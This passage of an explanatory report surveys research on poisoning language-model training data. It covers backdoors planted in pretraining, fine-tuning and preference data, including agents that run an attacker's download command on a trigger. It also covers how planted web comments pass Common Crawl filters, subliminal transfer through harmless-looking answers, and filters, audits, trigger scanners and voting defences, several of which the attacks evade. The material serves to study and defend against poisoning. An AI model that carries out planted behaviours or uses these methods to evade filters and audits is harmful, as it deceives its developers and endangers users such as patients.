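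### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested which of the two matters. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each of these eight set-ups at random positions, and ran each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, producing 72 models.

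The documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish only after the trigger.

The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means each token is on average as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely ones. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 planted documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

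The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the share fell more than twentyfold. At the older figure of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 such documents for the largest model.

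### Why the count mattered

During training, models of different sizes also responded to the trigger to a similar degree once they had been trained on the same number of planted documents, although the larger models had by then been trained on far more clean text.

In an experiment that used less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen.

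A plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase. Each planted document adjusts the weights towards writing gibberish after that phrase, and a clean document would reverse the adjustment only if it taught the model to write something else there. Random label errors are different because correct labels on the same subjects contradict them.

Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by the extra clean text. They also found that planted examples were less effective when many fell into the same training batch. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, and a crowded batch uses up many examples in one update.

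### Fine-tuning, and clean data that help the attacker

The number of planted examples mattered in fine-tuning too. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but planted examples that showed it complying when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the backdoor worked.

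They repeated the experiment on a commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 planted examples were enough to make it switch to German on more than 80% of triggered prompts, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, mattered much more than the size of the dataset. When they reduced it to a sixteenth, the number of planted examples needed rose from 20 to 90. A hospital that fine-tunes on 100,000 of its own records could therefore be vulnerable to fewer than 100 planted ones.

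Adding enough sound data to outnumber the bad, a defence NSA mentions, would not have worked here and can even backfire. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another copy's habits by training on its output, even when the text seems unrelated to them. A second copy, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the unmodified model had written for other users, the fine-tuned copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

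Their explanation is that the planted lists alone leave it unclear whether German goes with the name or with the task of continuing numbers. Training attributes it to the task, which makes up much more of the prompt, so nothing shows in ordinary conversation. Clean lists rule the task out and leave the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + q·m)).

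L is the strength of the habit on conversational prompts that contain the trigger, from 0 to 1. There are n planted examples and m clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the planted ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to train the model to link the habit to the task and to the trigger. If we use the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, then with 5,000 planted examples L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. With 100 planted examples and the same clean data, L is 0.06. The experiments also showed that clean data can't make up for too few planted examples, since the model needed about 500 planted lists however many clean ones it had.

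The effect can occur without one model teaching another. With 600 outdated bird names as the planted data, adding 20,000 examples with current names raised the share of answers written in a nineteenth-century persona from 8% to 72% on prompts containing the trigger. Unrelated clean data usually had little or no such effect. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned only small language models and did not test pretraining. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, the result depends on the planted examples' share of the training data rather than their number.

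Clarke and colleagues also found a drawback of inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds a truthful instruction to bad training examples. When they fine-tuned a model only on examples of cheating with such an instruction, 6.7% of its answers to general questions under that instruction were harmful or hostile. When these examples made up only 20% of the training data and the rest were clean examples with an ordinary instruction, the figure rose to 15.7%, because the inoculation instruction had become a trigger for such answers. Testing the bad examples alone would have missed most of the effect.

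### Harder behaviours and later training

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic, which took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". When the researchers continued pretraining Pythia on clean text, a backdoor that made the model switch to German slowly became less reliable. A short round of fine-tuning meant to imitate safety training reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero in Pythia and to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But that round consisted of German questions with English answers, the reverse of the planted behaviour, and a developer who did not know what the attacker had planted could not target it so precisely.

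Further training that does not specifically target the planted behavior can leave much of it in place. In one experiment, *Thought-Transfer* (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on poisoned reasoning examples, then gave it preference training on 10,000 clean mathematics examples. The attack success rate fell but stayed above 50%, and the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks also fell.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. Planted documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens and linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing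 a particular company's name, which a user might type in an ordinary request.

The researchers tested each agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 requests containing a trigger. With the file-path trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once for 92.7% of requests, and in 50.9% of single attempts. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did so at least once for 51.9% of requests, and the smallest model for 13.1%. The rare-string trigger was much less effective, working on 10.5% of requests for the largest model. Preference training and reinforcement learning on clean data barely reduced these rates. The agents almost never produced the command without a trigger, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tests.

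This attack needed far more than 250 documents. In Hu and colleagues' single runs with 250, no model of any size produced the command. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model produced it at least once for 1.4% of requests. Their documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them contain slightly more text in total than the 250 in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore depends on the behaviour they want to plant.

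It is also unclear what happens in the largest models. No one appears to have published a repeat of the 250-document experiment on models above 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found that success rates were still rising with model size at 4 billion parameters, and they describe frontier models as orders of magnitude larger than their own.

### From a web comment to a training set

In these experiments, the researchers put the planted text straight into the training data. Text planted on the web gets there only if crawlers collect it and filters keep it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much text would get through if an attacker posted it in comments on other people's websites. Commenting reaches all kinds of sites, unlike buying expired web addresses or editing Wikipedia before a snapshot.

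The researchers looked for comment sections in 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. To avoid posting on real sites, they replaced existing comments in the archived copies with planted ones and ran the pages through the software used to prepare Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The table applies their rates to 186,000 pages.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
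|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 6,324 |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 4,547 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 1,310 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 529 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 249 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, so the overall rate is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. An attacker would therefore have to try about 186,000 pages to get planted text into 250 training documents. One who skipped pages without comments would need to post only about 6,300 times, which is easy to automate.

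The filters evaluate whole pages, so a false comment below a good article is likely to pass with it. Pages with their original comments survived filtering at a rate of 7.2%, similar to pages with planted comments. Graf and colleagues also had a language model repeatedly revise the planted comments to get past the filters, but the revised comments did not survive at a significantly higher rate.

Posting would be harder on live sites than in the simulation, which did not include spam filters. Only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) accepted them from people without an account. Other developers may use stricter filters than Dolma 3's.

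The planted comments were also much shorter than Souly and colleagues' documents, so 250 of each would not be equivalent. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, which puts 250 of them at about 12,500 tokens. That is 3% of the 420,000 tokens in the original experiment, and nobody has shown that so little text is enough.

Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in the more than one million advertising slots they examined in the archive. The archive stores a page before its scripts run, and about 93% of the slots were empty placeholders for content that would load later. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames whose text the crawler could not read. About 6% of slots contained readable text, but none of it came from advertisers.

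Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test this step, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase pages containing different kinds of planted text. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of pages and a trigger string in 6.7%, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore stop most attacks like Souly and colleagues' but would keep many plausible falsehoods, such as a comment that two drugs are safe together.

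### What planted claims did to models

Graf and colleagues then pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data containing such claims. The planted passages favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. Each model's score was the share of new comparisons in which it gave the answer favouring the promoted company a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained on clean data scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added, before and after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on clean example answers).

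| Parameters | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted | Effect kept at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 | 9.5 → 5.5 | 18.6 → 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 20.1 → 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 | 15.1 → 2.9 | 19.6 → 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 17.6 → 2.7 | 20.7 → 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 18.7 → 3.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 | 14% |

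The results from before instruction tuning also fit the idea that the amount of planted text matters more than its share. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the 65-million model at 0.01% and the 709-million model at 0.001% were trained on similar amounts of planted text, about 260,000 and 284,000 tokens. The effects were similar, at 9.5 and 11.1 points. With ten times as much planted text, they were 18.6 and 17.6 points.

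At 50 tokens per comment, 260,000 tokens is about 5,200 comments. At the funnel's rates, an attacker would have to post about 130,000 comments to get that many into the training set. In the larger models, instruction tuning would then remove most of the resulting shift.

Larger models kept less of a planted opinion in this experiment, but in Hu and colleagues' experiment they were more likely to carry out a planted command, possibly because instruction tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions but doesn't include the trigger. The studies also used different measures and model sizes, so they don't show how later training changes the effects of planted text in general.

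### Poisoned preferences

An attacker who tampers with preference data swaps the labels that mark which of two answers is better. Random swaps do little damage, but an attacker can choose which pairs to swap.

The loss for direct preference optimization shows why it matters which pairs an attacker swaps. Let p be the probability the model assigns to the truly better answer winning. A correctly recorded pair pushes the model towards that answer with a strength proportional to 1 − p, and a swapped pair pushes it away with a strength proportional to p. If a share e of the pairs on some kind of prompt are swapped, the two effects balance when (1 − e)(1 − p) = e·p, which gives p = 1 − e. Swapping 5% of pairs at random would therefore leave p at 95%. But if the attacker swaps every pair that contains a trigger, e is 1 for those prompts, and training pushes p towards zero. Clean pairs without the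 trigger counteract this only to the extent that the model responds similarly to prompts with and without it.

Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr tested this kind of attack in 2023, with a trigger meant to make a model comply with any harmful request. According to Clarke and colleagues, the attack failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. In a set of 20,000 comparisons, 5% is 1,000. One clinician with a rating button could hardly submit that many without being noticed, but a contractor who supplies the comparisons might.

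That threshold may not hold for datasets of other sizes. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of poisoning after pretraining, including Rando and Tramèr's, did not vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data, so they cannot show whether the share of poisoned examples or their number matters. Rando and Tramèr's 2023 attack also had to pass through a reward model before it reached the assistant.

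Newer attacks target direct preference optimization, which doesn't train a separate reward model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses an attack that works directly on the preference pairs. *GREAT* (2025) develops backdoors triggered by emotional language, so a user could activate one without typing an unusual phrase.

### Attempts on the open web

Poison Fountain, a protest project that began in January 2026, tries to poison AI systems by getting AI companies' crawlers to collect corrupted text. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that the project asks website owners to add links that lead crawlers to the text, and that published research on poisoning inspired it. According to Futurism, a source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. The project's effect on models, if any,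 is unknown.

AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that plants false stories for AI systems to pick up. Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can repeat a page it has just retrieved, so this does not show that the story changed any model's weights.

Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) describes a widely shared experiment in which a journalist published a web page with an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, and put himself first. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite the title, the chatbots almost certainly got the ranking from live search rather than training, because developers don't retrain and release a model within a day.

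These cases show that planted pages can change the answers of deployed products through retrieval. They neither show nor rule out that planted text has changed a deployed model through training. A partial test for a false claim is to turn off search and ask a model released after the page appeared. A backdoor would be harder to confirm because the model behaves normally until someone supplies the trigger.

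## Can planted training data be filtered out, or detected after training?

A developer can look for planted text by filtering the dataset before training or by examining the model afterwards. Planted text is easier to deal with if it is caught before training, because deleting a file afterwards does not change the weights. But every filter relies on planted examples differing from ordinary ones in some particular way, and an attacker who knows the filter can try to remove that difference.

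### How the filters work

Deduplication software computes a short fingerprint of each document, or of its overlapping phrases, and keeps one document from each matching group. This works against someone who posts the same comment on thousands of websites. It would probably have missed the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment because they had little in common except the trigger phrase.

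A word-frequency test compares how often each word appears in the suspect dataset and in a trusted one, then removes examples containing words that are unexpectedly common. It depends on the attack needing an unusual word. Anomaly detectors, which are more general, build a statistical model of typical text and score each example by how badly it fits.

Clustering methods work on embeddings, as document search does. Examples that teach the same hidden behaviour may lie close together, so one method splits the data into groups and flags a small, tight group as suspicious. Another, called spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most and removes the examples furthest along it. Both methods need most of the data to be clean so that the planted examples stand out.

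A model judge can be used to screen each example for removal. It can catch a harmful idea expressed in ordinary words if the harm is visible in a single example. Paraphrasing keeps every example and uses a second model to rewrite the answers. This should break attacks that depend on exact wording, but in Graf and colleagues' test, most plausible false claims survived.

These filters stop many known attacks. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, a word-frequency test and a model judge, on existing poisoned datasets. Where the planted examples contained an odd inserted word, both filters flagged all of them. The word test flagged no harmless examples, and the judge flagged 6% of them. On a subtler dataset about Israeli dishes, the word test found none of the planted examples, while a judge given a description of the attack found all of them. A judge given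 the attacker's codebook removed all 1,035 examples that hid a code in multiple-choice answers and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for image-and-text data that looks for repeated phrases and odd pairings between images and captions. A small planted set should leave such patterns because it must push training repeatedly in one direction to work. The filter combined six measures of these patterns and removed 98.4% of planted examples on average across 19 attack set-ups, along with 5.4% of clean ones. It failed against some attackers who had designed their examples around it, and it removed good data when nobody had planted anything. Because it relies on comparing images with text, these figures don't carry over to text-only datasets.

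### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, which none of these filters was built for. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They deleted anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student then named the teacher's animal more often when asked for its favourite. Clarke and colleagues relied on the same effect when they used lists of numbers to teach a model to answer in German.

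The student learns to imitate the tokens the teacher chose, a few of which differ from those the student would have chosen. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier researchers found the effect disappears if training ignores those tokens.

Reading the examples one by one doesn't help. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a biased teacher picks a certain phrase 52% of the time and an ordinary model picks it 50% of the time. Seeing the phrase once raises the odds that the teacher is biased by only 4%. Over 10,000 examples, the phrase appears about 5,200 times instead of 5,000, an excess of four standard deviations. Training combines the small effects of all 10,000 examples, whereas a judge assessing them separately has almost no evidence for each decision. A test on the whole dataset could detect the excess if the developer knew which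 phrase to count. But among 100,000 candidate phrases, about three would show an excess that large by chance.

The original effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing text at the start of a conversation. In one run, a student model named the wolf in 50% of answers when the prompt matched the one used in training, 20% with a different prompt and 13% with none. Cloud and colleagues saw almost no effect when the student came from a different model family than the teacher. Given these limits, a developer could reasonably have assumed that subliminal learning mattered little outside the lab.

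### Phantom Transfer and its eleven defences

Draganov and colleagues made a version that works between different models and in ordinary text. They took prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instruction examples, and had a teacher model write a short answer to each after telling it to favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then discarded every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns for the target, or in which a model judge, run three times, detected any hint of favour. The surviving answers look harmless, such as one that converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit.

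They fine-tuned four students on the results: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. Each student's score was the share of 50 "name your favourite" questions it answered with the target. Students trained on clean data scored near zero. The table gives GPT-4.1's percentage scores after six of the defences, with Gemma-3 as the teacher.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
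| Remove 10% at random (control) | 64 | 80 | 33 | 50 |
| Word frequency, against ordinary Alpaca | 74 | 86 | 10 | 54 |
| Word frequency, against a clean version of the same dataset | 80 | 88 | 20 | 52 |
| Judge not told about the attack | 74 | 74 | 31 | 58 |
| Judge told the target and the method | 66 | 64 | 22 | 56 |
| Paraphrase every answer | 44 | 60 | 8 | 44 |

With 50 questions, each figure has a standard error of up to 7 points, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The word tests and judges flagged between 0.1% and 5.8% of the planted examples. On a clean dataset, the basic word test flagged 3.6% of examples and the basic judge 7.8%, so they did no better than picking examples at random.

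Four of the other five defences looked for outliers or clusters in embeddings. The fifth was a classifier trained on real planted examples for the same four targets, and no real defender would have such examples. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the student, scores after the embedding methods ranged from 30% to 82%. The classifier reduced the score for Stalin to zero but left the other three targets at 34–56%.

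Paraphrasing was more effective than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call its effect marginal. In GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut the score for Reagan from 78% to 24% and for Stalin from 59% to 22%. The effect was not reliable, however, and the score for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

The test was harder on the filters than most real attacks would be, because nearly all the datasets were entirely poisoned. Clustering has no clean majority to compare against in such a dataset, and a filter that removes 6% of it leaves only poisoned examples. When the researchers mixed in clean data, the effect depended on the proportion of planted examples, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. An attacker who could add only a few hundred examples to a large dataset would probably achieve little, but a supplier who wrote the whole dataset would not face that limit.

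The planted trait, naming Reagan as a favourite, was also mild compared with recommending a dangerous dose, and nobody has shown that a precise medical falsehood can be passed on this way. The study covers only fine-tuning on short answers, and the researchers did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything. They also planted a conditional trait, in which mentions of Reagan made the student favour Catholicism, using 25,000 planted examples and 25,000 clean ones. The informed judge and the paraphrasing failed against that too.

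### Planted examples from a crowd

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested filters where planted examples were a small minority, as they would be if one user contributed them to a hospital's training data. They mixed 100 planted examples into 5,040 genuine mathematics questions and answers. The attack aimed to leak data rather than spread false answers, and it made the finished model more likely to repeat questions that other people had contributed. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of training questions that an outsider could recover nearly word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.44%.

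They tried three anomaly detectors and a model judge. F1 combines a filter's precision, the share of flagged examples that really are planted, with its recall, the share of planted examples that it flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best detector had a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388, for an F1 of 0.378. F1 is 1 for a perfect filter and falls towards zero if either precision or recall does. These scores mean the detector caught about 38 planted examples, missed about 60, and removed about 65 genuine ones by mistake. In another run, 50 planted examples were enough to raise the leak to 8.84%, so this filter would probably not have prevented it.

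The detector achieved even this only when it examined the answers alone, and it caught nothing when given the questions alone. The researchers also set the detectors to flag 2% of the data, the share they knew to be planted, whereas a real developer would have to guess that number. The judge caught 4% of the planted examples. The planted examples were all sensible mathematics with no false or harmful statements, so the judge had little to object to.

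### Medical falsehoods that the benchmarks missed

False medical articles should be easier to catch, because a knowledgeable reader can see they are wrong. Alber and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write such articles, about 600 tokens each, and mixed them into The Pile, a public training dataset. Most of The Pile's medical content comes from PubMed, a moderated database of research papers, but a significant share comes from Common Crawl, where nobody checks it.

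The researchers first trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens, of which 0.5% or 1% came from the false articles. They then reduced the share, and the smallest that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001%, in a model with 4 billion parameters trained on about 100 billion tokens. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the paper's finding that one million tokens of vaccine misinformation, in 2,000 articles that cost US$5 to generate, increased harmful content by 4.8%. People judged the answers. The result is statistically weak, with a p-value of 0.038 according to a digest by Carew, and a replication would be useful.

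The problem did not show up in any of the five medical tests: MedQA (built from licensing exams), PubMedQA (research abstracts), MedMCQA (medical entrance exams), and the clinical knowledge and professional medicine parts of MMLU. An exam covering all of medicine has few questions on any one vaccine, so a hospital that chose its assistant by exam scores would have had no warning.

Alber and colleagues then tried to repair the models. They added an instruction to follow the best medical evidence, supplied relevant abstracts from a collection of 23 million, and fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 sound medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced harmful output. But the models had not been trained to follow instructions or use retrieved text, so the first two remedies might work better on an assistant with that training.

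Checking the model's answers against a knowledge graph did help. The graph is a database of 416,302 medical facts, each consisting of two concepts and the relation between them, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". GPT-4 extracts statements of this form from each answer. Software then finds the closest concepts and relation in the graph and flags the answer if the graph doesn't contain that combination. A separate step handles negation, so "aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke" passes because the graph doesn't list aspirin as a treatment for it.

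When judging whole passages, the check caught about 92% of the harmful ones (recall 0.919), with a precision of 0.803 and an F1 of 0.857. Its false alarms are a bigger problem than the precision suggests. The paper also reports an accuracy of 0.781, which together with the precision and recall implies that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. If 5% of an assistant's real answers were harmful, only about 8% of the flagged answers would be, so a pharmacist would soon stop reading the warnings.

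The graph is also only as complete as its sources. It was compiled automatically from PubMed, and TechSpot points out that the medical literature contains treatments that later evidence has overturned. The relations the paper describes include what a drug treats, causes or interacts with. Catching a wrong dose for a kidney patient would need a different reference, such as the hospital's own dosing table.

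### Auditing a finished model

A behavioural audit checks a trained model for odd behaviour by questioning it. Draganov and colleagues tried several kinds of audit on their poisoned students. Petri, a tool in which one model questions another over several turns, gave the poisoned models scores close to those of the clean one. Direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" worked better. A judge flagged something odd in every evaluation of the simple attack, but also in 30% of evaluations of the clean model. Direct questioning did much worse when the planted preference appeared only after a trigger.

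Having the model from before fine-tuning helps an auditor, who can then look for changes. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) built an audit for planted content that appears whenever the model does a certain kind of task, such as writing verse, without needing a trigger word. They ran both models on prompts from 141 tasks and measured how far their next-token predictions differed. For the three tasks with the largest differences, they collected full answers and searched for words that appeared in at least 60% of the new model's answers and never in the old model's.

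The audit identified the right task in 56 of 108 poisoned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Many of the other 52 were weakly poisoned and rarely produced the planted content. The audit found 45 of the 53 models that produced it in at least 60% of answers. It also wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, which had come to use the phrase "make sure" habitually.

The audit performed worse when the fine-tuning data covered more tasks, because ordinary training had changed the model in so many places. With 20 harmless tasks, it identified the poisoned task in eight of 12 poisoned models, but with 40 or 100 it did so in at most two. Checking ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to eight but took about three times as much work. When the researchers left the poisoned task off the list, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. A hospital would have to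 include kidney dosing among its tasks to have much chance of finding a problem there. A search for repeated words is also better suited to finding a planted slogan than a wrong number that varies from patient to patient.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider both data auditing and model auditing significantly underdeveloped. They report one real-world case, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model in 2025, and users could then bypass the model's safety rules. They cite an account that Pliny co-wrote, so the evidence comes from the attacker rather than an audit.

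### Scanning for a trigger

Some tools are designed to recover a backdoor's trigger without prior knowledge of what the backdoor does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Because models memorize parts of their training data, the scanner has the model generate text freely and collects fragments that keep recurring. It then ranks them by their effect on the model's predictions and on its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words influence the next one.

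*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%, at 95% confidence. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. When the planted behaviour was insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner recovered a working trigger from most, but not all, of six models.

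The method requires the trigger to appear in the generated text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated passages was related to Harry Potter. Comparing the suspect model's internal activity with a second model's made that passage stand out, although the passage would not have triggered the backdoor.

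Other researchers look for the trigger in the model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports a fixed statistical rule that ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, without running either model. The rule failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to it, and adapting did not make the attack less effective.

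A hospital could instead try to detect a backdoor when it activates. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. However, the researchers already knew the triggers. The features that detected a trigger also did not always control the behaviour that followed, so suppressing them could leave the backdoor working.

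### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Once someone notices a bad answer, the developer will want to know which examples caused it. Data attribution methods estimate this. The exact test would be to retrain the model without each example in turn, which is far too expensive, so most methods approximate it. If *w* are the weights and η is the learning rate, one training step on an example changes the loss on the bad answer by about

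ΔL(answer) ≈ −η · ∇L(answer) · ∇L(example),

where ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which changing *w* would increase the loss fastest. When the two gradients point the same way, the loss on the bad answer falls, so the example made that answer more likely.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trace a model's answer to the training examples that influenced it. They train the model briefly towards the answer and away from it, then check which training examples become easier or harder to predict. This outperformed earlier methods in their tests, but they still describe attribution as an open problem.

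Tracing a model's behaviour to planted data is difficult partly because the researcher must decide what to trace. A model may have trained on planted examples that pair a trigger with a wrong answer, and on harmless ones that pair the same trigger with a right answer. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tests methods on this case, where a useful method must identify only the planted examples, and finds that the result depends on how the researcher defines the behaviour. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that any single type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method whose result suits them. A vendor in a dispute over a harmful prescription would have a motive to do this.

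Investigators can also retrieve candidate training files instead of using gradients. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes a procedure for code-completion models. The procedure starts from a report of a bad completion, retrieves training files that might be responsible, checks them and sets aside any poisoned ones. It repeats the search until the remaining files appear harmless.

Attribution is most promising when a few training examples caused the problem. In Phantom Transfer, thousands of answers each contributed a little to the effect, and the ones ranked most influential would probably look as harmless as the rest.

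### A guarantee by majority vote

The evidence for filters and audits is limited to how often they worked in tests. Splitting the training data gives a mathematical guarantee, whatever the planted examples contain. The developer divides the data into separate slices, using a fixed rule that assigns each example by its content, then trains one model on each slice and has the models vote on every question. Each planted example enters only one slice, so it can change at most one vote.

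Suppose 10,000 prescriptions are divided among 101 models, about 99 each, and 70 models call a new prescription unsafe while 31 call it safe. If an attacker had added 19 examples, they could have changed at most 19 votes, so the count without them would still have been at least 51 to 50 for "unsafe". With 20 added examples, the clean count might have been 50 to 51, so the verdict is guaranteed against only 19. To withstand the 30 mislabelled kidney doses that a spot check could miss, the vote would have to be at least 81 to 20. If the attacker altered existing prescriptions instead of adding new ones, the guarantee would cover half as many changes, because each could affect two models, the one that lost the original and the one that received the altered copy.

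This defense is impractical for large models. Protection against 250 planted documents takes at least 501 models, even if they would otherwise all agree. The largest dataset in Souly and colleagues' experiment had 260 billion tokens, which leaves about 519 million per slice. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the 13-billion-parameter model trained on the whole dataset. Giving each of the 501 models a full-sized dataset would require 501 times as much data and computing power, and the hospital would have to run all 501 to answer a single question.

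Voting also requires answers that can be counted, which makes it hard to use for free text because two models rarely write the same paragraph. It remains practical for small classifiers with a short list of possible answers, such as one that marks prescriptions safe or unsafe. Even then, it guarantees only that the planted examples did not decide the vote. If the honest labels are wrong in most slices, the majority will be wrong too.

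## Can records of origin show that data are what they claim to be?

Developers can use filters and audits to look for signs of tampering in the data or the finished model. They can also check where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it since. This check can expose a swapped file even if its contents look as harmless as the planted answers in Phantom Transfer, but it helps only if the original file was sound.

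### Four records for one file

Suppose a university publishes a file of 10,000 prescriptions labelled safe or unsafe, and the hospital's vendor wants to fine-tune a model on it.

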